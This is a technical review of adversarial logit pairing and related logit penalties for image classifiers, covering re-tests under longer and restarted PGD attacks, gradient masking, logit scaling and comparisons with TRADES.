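Kannan and colleagues give two figures for ALP's black-box accuracy on ImageNet. Their table lists 46.7%, but their text reports that pairing raised accuracy from 36.5%, the score of multi-step adversarial training, to 47.1%. Ensemble adversarial training also scored 47.1% in the same comparison, so they may have copied the number from the wrong row. The discrepancy hardly affects their claim that ALP tied with ensemble adversarial training, since 46.7% is close to 47.1%. The tie did depend on the transfer attack they built with an ALP model.

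ALP did slightly better with ResNet-101 than with Inception v3 in the white-box test (30.2% vs. 27.9%) but much worse in the black-box test (36.0% vs. 46.7%), so its benefit against transfer attacks seems to depend heavily on the architecture.

Both networks did worse under white-box attacks than under black-box attacks, as expected without gradient masking. ALP passed a check that had revealed masking in one-step adversarial training, but passing it does not rule out masking.

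### Results for the cheap methods

Kannan and colleagues tested squeezing on MNIST and clean logit pairing on SVHN against multi-step adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training | White-box | Black-box | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-step adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | Multi-step adversarial | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
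| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which both take little compute, matched adversarial training against black-box attacks and came within seven percentage points of it in the white-box tests, although neither network was trained on adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing was also tested on MNIST, where logit squeezing did slightly better.

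Surprisingly, training with Gaussian noise alone raised white-box accuracy on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a sign that other simple changes to training might also improve robustness. But a gain this large from random noise could equally mean that the attack was failing to find adversarial examples that still existed.

Kannan and colleagues did not release any models trained with the methods that need little compute. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained their own MNIST network with squeezing and noise. Even under the default PGD attack, its accuracy was 70.6%, well below the published 86.4%.

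### What the authors conceded

Kannan and colleagues presented ALP as the state of the art in defence research, but warned that none of their methods was sufficient to secure a real system and that later attacks might defeat them. They also had no certificate guaranteeing that the true robustness was close to the measured figures.

Kannan et al. expected ALP to improve as attacks improved. The pairing term works with any method of producing adversarial examples, so a defender could replace PGD with a stronger attack when one appeared. They also proposed pairing the network's intermediate features instead of its logits.

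## Longer and repeated attacks on logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most ten steps to measure the 27.9% accuracy of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) on ImageNet. Later in 2018, two groups tested how much of this robustness remained under longer or repeated attacks. Engstrom and colleagues attacked one released network with many more steps. Mosbach and colleagues also varied the step size, restarted the attack up to 10,000 times, and tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two penalties that need less computation than ALP.

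### From 20 steps to 1,000

Engstrom and colleagues began with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released with their models. Its PGD attack took 20 steps by default, twice the maximum in the original tests. Raising the number to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. As in the original white-box tests, the budget was 16 and the attacker had the network's weights.

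When the attack aimed at a class chosen at random from the 999 wrong ones, the network gave that class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also scored roughly 0% at this budget, so ALP had added no measurable robustness.

According to their published code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a 50-layer ResNet v2 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the original paper's 27.9% came from an Inception v3. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from unreleased models, which they were still investigating. The accuracy of those models under a 1,000-step attack remains unknown.

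The reply is fair about one number but does little to defend the method. Kannan and colleagues had released the network as an example of ALP, and their tests of the unreleased models had used even fewer steps than the default in their code. The smaller images probably do not explain the failure either. They have 12,288 pixel values, compared with 268,203 for a full-sized Inception v3 input, and under the linear account of adversarial examples, having fewer values to change should make the attack harder.

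### The loss around an image

To see why the attack needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss near individual test images. They moved each image x in two directions at once and computed

loss( x + a · r₁ + b · r₂ )

for many values of a and b. The first direction, r₁, is the sign of the gradient at x, which is the direction FGSM would take. The second, r₂, moves each pixel value up or down at random. The result is a surface whose height is the loss.

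For some images, the loss surface of the ALP network was bumpier than that of an ordinary network, and the loss was unusually low close to the image. The local slope there reflects the bumps, so it gives an attack little information about where the loss is high. Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss at every step of the attack. The attack took longer to produce a wrong answer on the ALP network than on the ordinary one, but it still succeeded, and they saw the same delay for nearly all images.

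Whether the delay counts as robustness depends on the measure. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a defence that fails after 100 steps as more resistant than one that fails after ten, although the worst-case accuracy of both is zero. The distinction could matter if the attacker had to query the model at every step. In the white-box setting, each step requires only one more forward and backward pass, so the attacker can overcome the defence by running the attack a little longer.

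Plots like these are suggestive but can mislead, because they show only two directions out of thousands. Mosbach and colleagues found cases where the shape of the surface did not match the outcome of the attack. They trained an MNIST network with ALP whose loss peaked at the original image, so that every small change lowered it. The network withstood their strongest attack on 88.9% of images, even though the surface suggested severe masking. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the same way had a surface that looked smooth enough for gradient-based attacks, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 10.7%.

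### Step size and restarts

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. They then searched over combinations of step size and number of steps for the best attack, and repeated it from many random starting points. An image counted as correctly classified only if every run failed.

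The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy. The default attack uses the usual PGD settings for each dataset. The tuned attack takes 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the other datasets, with a larger step size. The third attack adds 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the others.

| Dataset | Penalty | Default attack | Tuned steps | Tuned steps and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
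| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 76.5. It needs 30 of those steps to get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region. With such small steps, it also tends to stop at the first local maximum of the loss it reaches. The tuned attack uses steps of 50, which can cross the whole region in four steps and skip over narrow maxima. This change alone lowered the accuracy of both MNIST networks under attack by more than 30 percentage points.

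To show how much the starting point matters, Mosbach and colleagues plotted histograms of the final loss for individual images over 10,000 runs of the attack on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing. A ten-class network must be wrong when the loss is above 2.30. For some images, the loss exceeded 2.30 only from a good starting point. A tester who ran the attack once would probably have recorded such an image as robust.

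If a share s of starting points leads to an adversarial example, the chance that R independent runs all miss it is

(1 − s)ᴿ

If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single run misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time, and 100 runs miss it about 90% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.005%. But if only one start in 10,000 succeeds, even 10,000 runs miss it about 37% of the time, so the last column of the table is still an upper bound.

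Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset. On the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, 291 of them survived one run of the tuned attack, but only 41 survived all 10,000 runs. On a network trained only on PGD examples, the number fell much less, from 927 to 880.

Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that Uesato and colleagues had recommended for cases of gradient masking. It estimates the gradient from the network's scores after small random changes to the image. From a single start, SPSA was much weaker than tuned PGD, leaving an accuracy of 44.8% on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing and 54.1% on the one with logit squeezing. An attack that follows an estimated gradient still moves in directions that increase the loss, so it can get stuck at the same local maxima as one that uses the exact gradient.

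*Square Attack* (2019) introduces an attack that uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. It adds vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly alters a randomly chosen square and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. On MNIST, one run with at most 20,000 queries per image reduced accuracy to 6.1% with clean logit pairing and 2.6% with logit squeezing. For logit squeezing, PGD with 10,000 restarts left a higher accuracy of 5.0%, although it can require two million gradient computations for one image. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was slightly less effective than restarted PGD, leaving 0.2% accuracy with clean logit pairing and 7.2% with logit squeezing.

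Two very different attacks therefore showed that the low-compute penalties gave almost no robustness. The original test of squeezing on MNIST used only 40 steps and one random start. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that testing with default PGD settings can be misleading, but the practice continued. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020), which proposes an improved version of ALP, analyses the original method with 40 steps on MNIST, ten on the house-number dataset SVHN and seven on CIFAR-10.

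### Adversarial pairing on three datasets

The results for ALP itself were less clear. Mosbach and colleagues added the pairing term to three kinds of training, which computed the classification loss on unaltered images only, on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images, or on attacked images only. In the first kind, attacked images enter training only through the pairing term. The table compares accuracy with and without pairing, under the default attack and under the tuned attack with restarts. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted, as in the original ImageNet tests.

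| Dataset | Attacked images in the classification loss | Default attack, no pairing | Default attack, pairing | Strongest attack, no pairing | Strongest attack, pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | Half | 95.6% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All | 95.2% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.0% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 18.6% | 21.8% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
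| CIFAR-10 | All | 16.0% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 3.9% | 17.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 25.1% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 25.5% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing raised accuracy on every dataset, by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, when half of the training images were adversarial, as Kannan and colleagues recommended. When all of them were adversarial, it made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST. This may be because pairing makes up for the weaker emphasis on adversarial images in mixed training, and so adds little when all the images are adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, mixed training with pairing still did worse than training only on adversarial images without pairing.

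Many of these differences are small for a test on 1,000 images. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way for the MNIST figures and the higher Tiny ImageNet figures. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is indistinguishable from zero, but the 4.1-point gain from mixed training is probably more than sampling noise. Mosbach and colleagues report only one network for each kind of training, so some of the variation may come from randomness in training. They also write that the network with no attacked images in its classification loss gained 1.7 points on MNIST, but by their own figures it gained 0.7 points and the network with mixed training gained 1.7.

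For CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16, twice the usual one for this dataset. A classifier that always answered "cat" would score 10% under any attack, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The best networks in the table reached only 10.7%, so neither adversarial training nor pairing produced a useful level of robustness at this budget.

Mosbach and colleagues tested a second network that Kannan and colleagues had released, which was trained on full ImageNet and then on Tiny ImageNet with the pairing term. It classified 72.0% of unaltered images correctly, far more than any network they had trained from scratch. Its accuracy fell to 31.8% under the default attack, which would have supported the original claims. Taking 400 steps lowered accuracy to 10.0%, and 100 restarts lowered it to 3.6%.

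This 3.6% accuracy is still higher than the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues measured. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, since Engstrom and colleagues tested a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both released networks used the version of ALP with no attacked images in the classification loss. On ImageNet photographs, that version failed under thorough attack, with accuracy falling to 0.6% and 3.6% for the released networks and 0.8% for the one that Mosbach and colleagues trained from scratch. Mosbach and colleagues still judged ALP less harshly overall because of their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with networks that also trained directly on attacked images.

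These results give the best available hint about the unreleased models, which were trained on mixed batches. The closest match is the Tiny ImageNet network with mixed training and pairing. Its accuracy was 26.3% under the ten-step default attack, by coincidence close to the published 27.9%, and fell to 13.5% under the strongest attack. If the unreleased models behaved similarly, they would have lost about half of their measured accuracy. But the comparison also counts against the original claim about pairing. Kannan and colleagues had found that pairing raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training without pairing already reached 25.1% under that attack, and adding pairing raised this only to 26.3%.

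### Objections to the training objective

Besides attacking the released network, Engstrom and colleagues criticised ALP's training objective. In the min-max problem, the attacker raises the loss on the attacked image and training lowers that same loss. In ALP, as they describe it, the attacker still raises that loss, but training lowers the loss on the unaltered image plus the pairing term.

This departure would be harmless if the attack always found the worst permitted change, the network classified every unaltered image correctly with near certainty, and the logits of each pair matched. The network would then also be right about the worst attacked copy, and so about every other permitted copy. In practice, PGD may miss the worst change and neither loss term reaches zero, so the network may accept poor performance on attacked images in exchange for better performance on ordinary ones.

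Engstrom and colleagues also object to training on targeted attacks and to computing part of the loss on unaltered images, which the min-max problem leaves out. Kannan and colleagues included unaltered images because they found that batches mixing them with adversarial images worked better and helped preserve ordinary accuracy.

The results of Mosbach and colleagues can be used to check both objections without the pairing term. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models trained on both unaltered and attacked images were as robust as models trained on attacked images alone (88.2% compared with 88.0% on MNIST, and 7.3% compared with 6.7% on CIFAR-10), so the unaltered images did no visible harm. On Tiny ImageNet, whether they did harm depended on the attack used in training. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the strongest attack towards a random class.

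| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Targeted attack in training | Untargeted attack in training |
|---|---|---|
| Half attacked images | 46.3% / 9.4% | 54.7% / 17.9% |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 45.2% / 13.5% | 37.4% / 20.1% |
| All attacked images | 41.2% / 16.3% | 19.6% / 12.5% |

In mixed training, replacing the targeted attack with an untargeted one raised robust accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, about twice as much as adding the pairing term, and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training. Adding pairing to the untargeted version gave the highest robust accuracy in the comparison, 20.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 17 points.

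Mosbach and colleagues present these results as confirming that untargeted attacks are better for training, but the last row is an exception. When every image was adversarial, the untargeted attack produced a less robust network than the targeted attack did, and it classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly. An untargeted attack at this budget may be too hard to learn from without some unaltered images in the batch. If so, the objections to targeted training and to unaltered images conflict, since the untargeted attack worked only when unaltered images were present.

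### Real robustness or leftover masking

Adding restarts sometimes reversed the ranking of networks with and without pairing. With one run of the tuned attack on MNIST, the network trained only on attacked images scored 92.7% without pairing and 93.8% with it. After 10,000 restarts, the scores were 88.0% and 85.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding restarts lowered the scores from 7.6% without pairing and 8.1% with it to 6.7% and 6.4%. The CIFAR-10 differences are tiny, but the MNIST reversal suggests that part of pairing's effect was to make adversarial examples harder to find.

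For mixed training, restarts removed much less of the benefit of pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, pairing led by 5.2 points with one run and 4.1 with 100. On CIFAR-10, its lead shrank from 3.5 points to 3.2. If the remaining gain came entirely from uneven loss surfaces, 100 restarts should have reduced it more. However, the restarts all used the same attack with the same settings, so they could have missed the same adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gain reflects real robustness.

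The best scores came from MNIST, where ALP reached 88.9% without any attacked images in the classification loss. The same training gave 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. MNIST is a poor guide to other images because a much simpler defence already works there. Most of its pixels have values near 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 recovers the original pixel. Only the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke, with values between 0.2 and 0.8, can be changed enough to round to the wrong value.

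A network that classifies rounded digits well should therefore keep much of its accuracy at this budget without adversarial training. A network can also learn a threshold that has the same effect during training. This doesn't work for colour photographs, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range and rounding them would destroy much of the picture. A high MNIST score may therefore show only that a network has learned to ignore small changes to black and white pixels.

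Rounding also shows that a defence can mask gradients and still provide robustness. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The protection is still largely real, because the attacker cannot change most of the rounded pixels. The MNIST network with a loss peak at the original image may be similar. Its distorted loss surface is a reason to test it with other attacks, but it does not prove that there are adversarial examples left to find.

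### AutoAttack and ordinary noise

A later test gives some evidence that the small gain on CIFAR-10 is real. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) tested several defences with AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). It includes Square Attack, which had worked well against the logit penalties that need little computation. The networks were an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

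| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.7% | 34.5% | 74.2% | 0.2% |
| TRADES | 75.8% | 35.5% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 74.5% | 37.7% | 56.2% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ALP did slightly better than both PGD adversarial training and TRADES. It beat adversarial training by 3.2 points, similar to the gain Mosbach and colleagues found for mixed training, but here the accuracies were well above the 10% that always giving the same answer would achieve. Gradient masking is also a less likely explanation, since part of AutoAttack does not use gradients. However, ALP lost 4.2 points on unaltered images, and a newer method, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, reached 50.3% under attack.

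On ImageNet, every defence in the table failed, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether ALP is worse than the alternatives. The ALP network's accuracy again depended heavily on the attack. When Guo and colleagues transferred PGD examples from an Inception v3 network, it still classified 55.7% of them correctly, close to its accuracy on unaltered images. NATTACK, a query attack, reduced its accuracy to 21.6%.

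They also measured how far an image can move before the network changes its answer. ALP made the network more robust to random changes but only slightly more robust to deliberate ones. In random directions, the ALP network for ImageNet tolerated a distance of 45.2, compared with 35.2 for an ordinary network. Under an iterated attack, the answer changed after an average of 3.0 very small steps, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary network and 19.9 for TRADES.

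That steadiness may be useful for other purposes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) describes ALP as having "unclear value" against attackers after the results of Engstrom and colleagues. But it reports that a released Tiny ImageNet network trained with ALP performed well under noise, blur and simulated weather. This was apparently the network whose accuracy Mosbach and colleagues reduced to 3.6%. Its predictions changed 41% less often than the comparison network's as these disturbances gradually altered a picture.

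## Logit penalties: smaller scores and real robustness

In the re-tests, the pairing term of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) added at most a few percentage points of robust accuracy against thorough attacks. This is partly because a network can lower the penalty just by making all its logits smaller.

### A lower penalty with the same answers

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is highest, so the network gives the same answers on both unaltered and attacked images. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums, so dividing its weights and biases by ten divides every logit by ten and reduces the pairing term to a hundredth of its value.

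Suppose that a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits (4, 0, 0), where the true class comes first, and that an attack changes them to (0, 4, 0). The squared difference is 4² + 4² = 32. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and the cross-entropy of the unaltered image only, as in the released ALP models, the loss is

0.036 + 0.5 × 32 ≈ 16.04

Multiplying all logits by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0), and the loss becomes

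0.850 + 0.5 × 0.32 ≈ 1.01

The attack still succeeds, because the second class has the highest logit on the attacked image. A network that resisted the attack and gave both images the logits (4, 0, 0) would have a loss of only 0.036, so the objective favours real robustness. But shrinking the logits achieves 94% of the possible reduction without making the network any more robust. Shrinking them still lowers the loss, from 18.04 to 1.21, when the cross-entropy also includes the attacked image and each image has a weight of one half.

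Shrinking the logits lowers the loss only up to a point, because the cross-entropy rises as the network becomes less confident. In the first version of the example, the loss is lowest, at about 1.00, when the logits are 7.5% of their original size. Real training can combine shrinking with learning, so a falling penalty is not enough to determine how much of each occurred.

Shrinking the logits does not force the attacker to make larger changes either. Take a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum w · x, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. An attacker with budget ε can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ignoring the limits on pixel values, so the classifier withstands every permitted change only if

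y · (w · x) > ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Halving the weights halves both sides, and the same images remain vulnerable.

### Very large logits

Large logits can make a network look robust too, by hiding the gradient from the attack. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇ₓ L = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

where z are the logits, p the probabilities and y the true class. If the true class leads a single rival by 20, the rival's probability is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, and p_y falls short of 1 by the same amount. Just below 1, the numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the part of the gradient that would push the true class's logit down disappears. The remaining part has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and if the lead grows somewhat beyond 100, that weight rounds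 to zero as well. An attack on the cross-entropy can therefore stall even if there are adversarial examples nearby.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of about 8. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness measurement much more accurate, without changing the network's answers.

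An attacker can also replace the cross-entropy. The margin loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017, uses the logits directly:

margin loss = (highest wrong logit) − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient contains no probability that could round to zero. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale:

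DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and adding a constant to all of them changes neither. The table shows the three losses for a correctly classified image before and after multiplying its logits by 0.1.

| Loss | Logits 20, 0, −5 | Logits 2, 0, −0.5 |
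|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.000000002 | 0.197 |
| Margin | −20 | −2 |
| DLR | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist pixel-wise attacks. They used ordinary PGD and their own Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress slows. Under Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

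DLR also gives an attack less guidance when all the wrong classes have the same logit, as in (4, 0, 0). Its value is then −1 however far the true class leads, so lowering the true class's logit does not improve it. The attack can still make progress by raising one wrong logit above the others. This weakness matters for label smoothing, which encourages equal logits for the wrong classes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, object that the margin and DLR losses ignore most of the logits. They keep the cross-entropy loss but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, and multiply by a number t. An earlier version of the method set t to 1 by trial and error. They now choose the t that makes the useful part of the gradient largest relative to the rounding error.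 With two classes, that means maximising t / (1 + eᵗ), which peaks at about t = 1.28, so the earlier choice was already close. They report stronger attacks than with the other losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Why small logits do not stop an attack

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient a hundred times smaller gives exactly the same step, unless it is so small that it rounds to zero. Unless the gradients are that small, their size therefore doesn't explain the early success of logit squeezing. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions small gradients near the original image as one feature of ALP's masking.

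With more than two classes, the scale of the logits has a secondary effect on cross-entropy attacks. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 and two wrong classes have logits of 2 and 0. Of the gradient's weight on the wrong classes, 88% goes to the closer one and 12% to the other. After multiplying the logits by 0.1, the shares are 55% and 45%, so the attack pushes more towards a class that is harder to reach. An attacker who knows the parameters can undo this by multiplying the logits by ten, or avoid it by using the margin loss.

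Small logits alone therefore do not explain why the default attacks failed on squeezed networks. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss surface, which is consistent with their finding that larger steps and many restarts removed nearly all of the apparent robustness. Rescaling the logits alone could not create new local peaks in the margin loss, so the penalty, or the random noise used with it in training, must have changed the function in some other way.

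Label smoothing has a similar history as a defence. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and others asked whether label smoothing and logit squeezing could replace adversarial training. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) write in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that such methods encourage smaller logits, which Shafahi and others associated with less overconfidence and more robustness. They add that critics have attributed the gains to obfuscated gradients. Saturation cannot be the obstacle to attacks here. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the training loss on an image is lowest when the true class's logit leads every other by ln(0.9 / 0.0111), or about 4.4. This is far below the lead of 20 at which rounding becomes a problem, so label smoothing should make the cross-entropy easier to attack in that respect.

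Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, examine what such penalties change besides the scale. They study a two-class linear classifier with the loss

(1 − α) · ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + α · f(z)

where z is the logit, with its sign chosen so that positive means correct, and f is a convex penalty such as z². Label smoothing is one case. Without the penalty, training on separable data keeps pushing the logits towards infinity. With it, every image has the same finite target, and training clusters the logits around that target as tightly as it can.

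For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues prove that the logit penalty turns the weights towards Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the average scores of two classes relative to their spread. The strength of the penalty mainly changes the length of the weight vector and has little effect on its direction. Since the length affects neither the answers nor the robustness, any real benefit must come from the direction. The theory explains how a logit penalty can improve ordinary accuracy and tolerance of random noise, but they tested no attacks, and the best direction for ordinary accuracy need not be the best for resisting an attacker.

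Fakorede and colleagues take the opposite approach, adding a term to adversarial training that widens the gap between the true class's probability and those of the other classes. They report better results against AutoAttack, the query attack SPSA, and Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack. If their results hold, a network can become more robust without becoming less confident.

### How TRADES differs from logit pairing

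The most successful relative of ALP is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues based on a division of the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. To show that reducing ordinary error can increase boundary error, Zhang, Xing and colleagues imagine points on a line whose true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50% each. The weight of the penalty in TRADES determines whether training favours reducing ordinary error or boundary error.

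With many classes, the objective is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

where p(x) is the list of probabilities for image x and β is the weight of the penalty. Fakorede and colleagues write the divergence in this order, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked image first. In both versions, a few steps of PGD on the divergence itself produce the attacked image. The attack has to start from a slightly altered copy, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original.

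| Part of the objective | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Unaltered images, with or without attacked copies | Unaltered images only |
| Penalty | Squared difference between logits | Divergence between probabilities |
| Purpose of the training attack | To cause a classification error | To make the penalty as large as possible |

The last row matters most. In TRADES, the attack raises the same penalty that training lowers. If the attack always found the worst case and the penalty reached zero, the network would give identical probabilities to every permitted copy of an image, so if it classified the original correctly, it would classify every copy correctly. In ALP, a zero penalty guarantees only that the original's logits match those of the one copy the attack found.

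TRADES is open to the scaling shortcut even though it uses probabilities. In the three-class example, the divergence between the predictions for (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) is 3.79, and multiplying the logits by 0.1 reduces it to 0.056. With β = 6, a common setting, the total loss falls from 22.8 to 1.2 while the attack still succeeds. A low training penalty is therefore no better evidence of robustness in TRADES than in ALP, and the case for TRADES depends on how its networks perform under attack.

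The record there is good. A method based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. Attackers had to move images 11.41% further on average to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues trained networks with ordinary adversarial training, ALP and TRADES, and attacked them at a budget of 8. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack.

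| Dataset and network | Attack | Adversarial training | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 50.3% | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 46.3% | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 47.8% | 49.7% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 28.4% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 23.9% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
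| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD | 59.0% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 43.0% | 45.7% | 46.6% |

On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack eliminated ALP's lead over adversarial training on ResNet-18 and reduced it from 4.8 points to 1.9 on the larger network. The lead of TRADES also shrank, from 3.3 points to 1.7 on ResNet-18 and from 6.4 to 2.6 on the larger network. On SVHN, however, both methods had larger gains over adversarial training under AutoAttack than under PGD.

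TRADES lost about five points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack replaced PGD, whereas the squeezed networks lost nearly all of theirs under thorough attack. Its accuracy of 48% to 50% is well below the 57% that Zhang, Xing and colleagues originally reported, although the networks and training settings differ. The ranking of ALP and TRADES is less settled than it looks in the table, because ALP scored two points higher on CIFAR-10 in the earlier AutoAttack comparison by Guo and colleagues.

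### Comparing the pattern of the logits

Liu and colleagues consider ALP's penalty too demanding, because it forces two different kinds of image to have logits of the same size. Their revised term compares only the relative sizes:

(1 − p_clean) · ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖ ‖²

f(x) is the list of logits for the original image, f(x′) is the list for its attacked copy, and ‖·‖ is the length of such a list as a vector. p_clean is the network's confidence on the original image, so images on which its confidence is low count for more.

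Dividing the logits by their length removes the original shortcut. In the three-class example, the squared distance stays at 2 when the logits shrink. The full objective adds five times the penalty to the cross-entropy on the attacked image, giving a loss of 4.39. Shrinking the logits tenfold raises the loss to 6.98 because the network becomes less sure of the original image. Enlarging them tenfold raises it to 40 because the network becomes very confident in its mistake.

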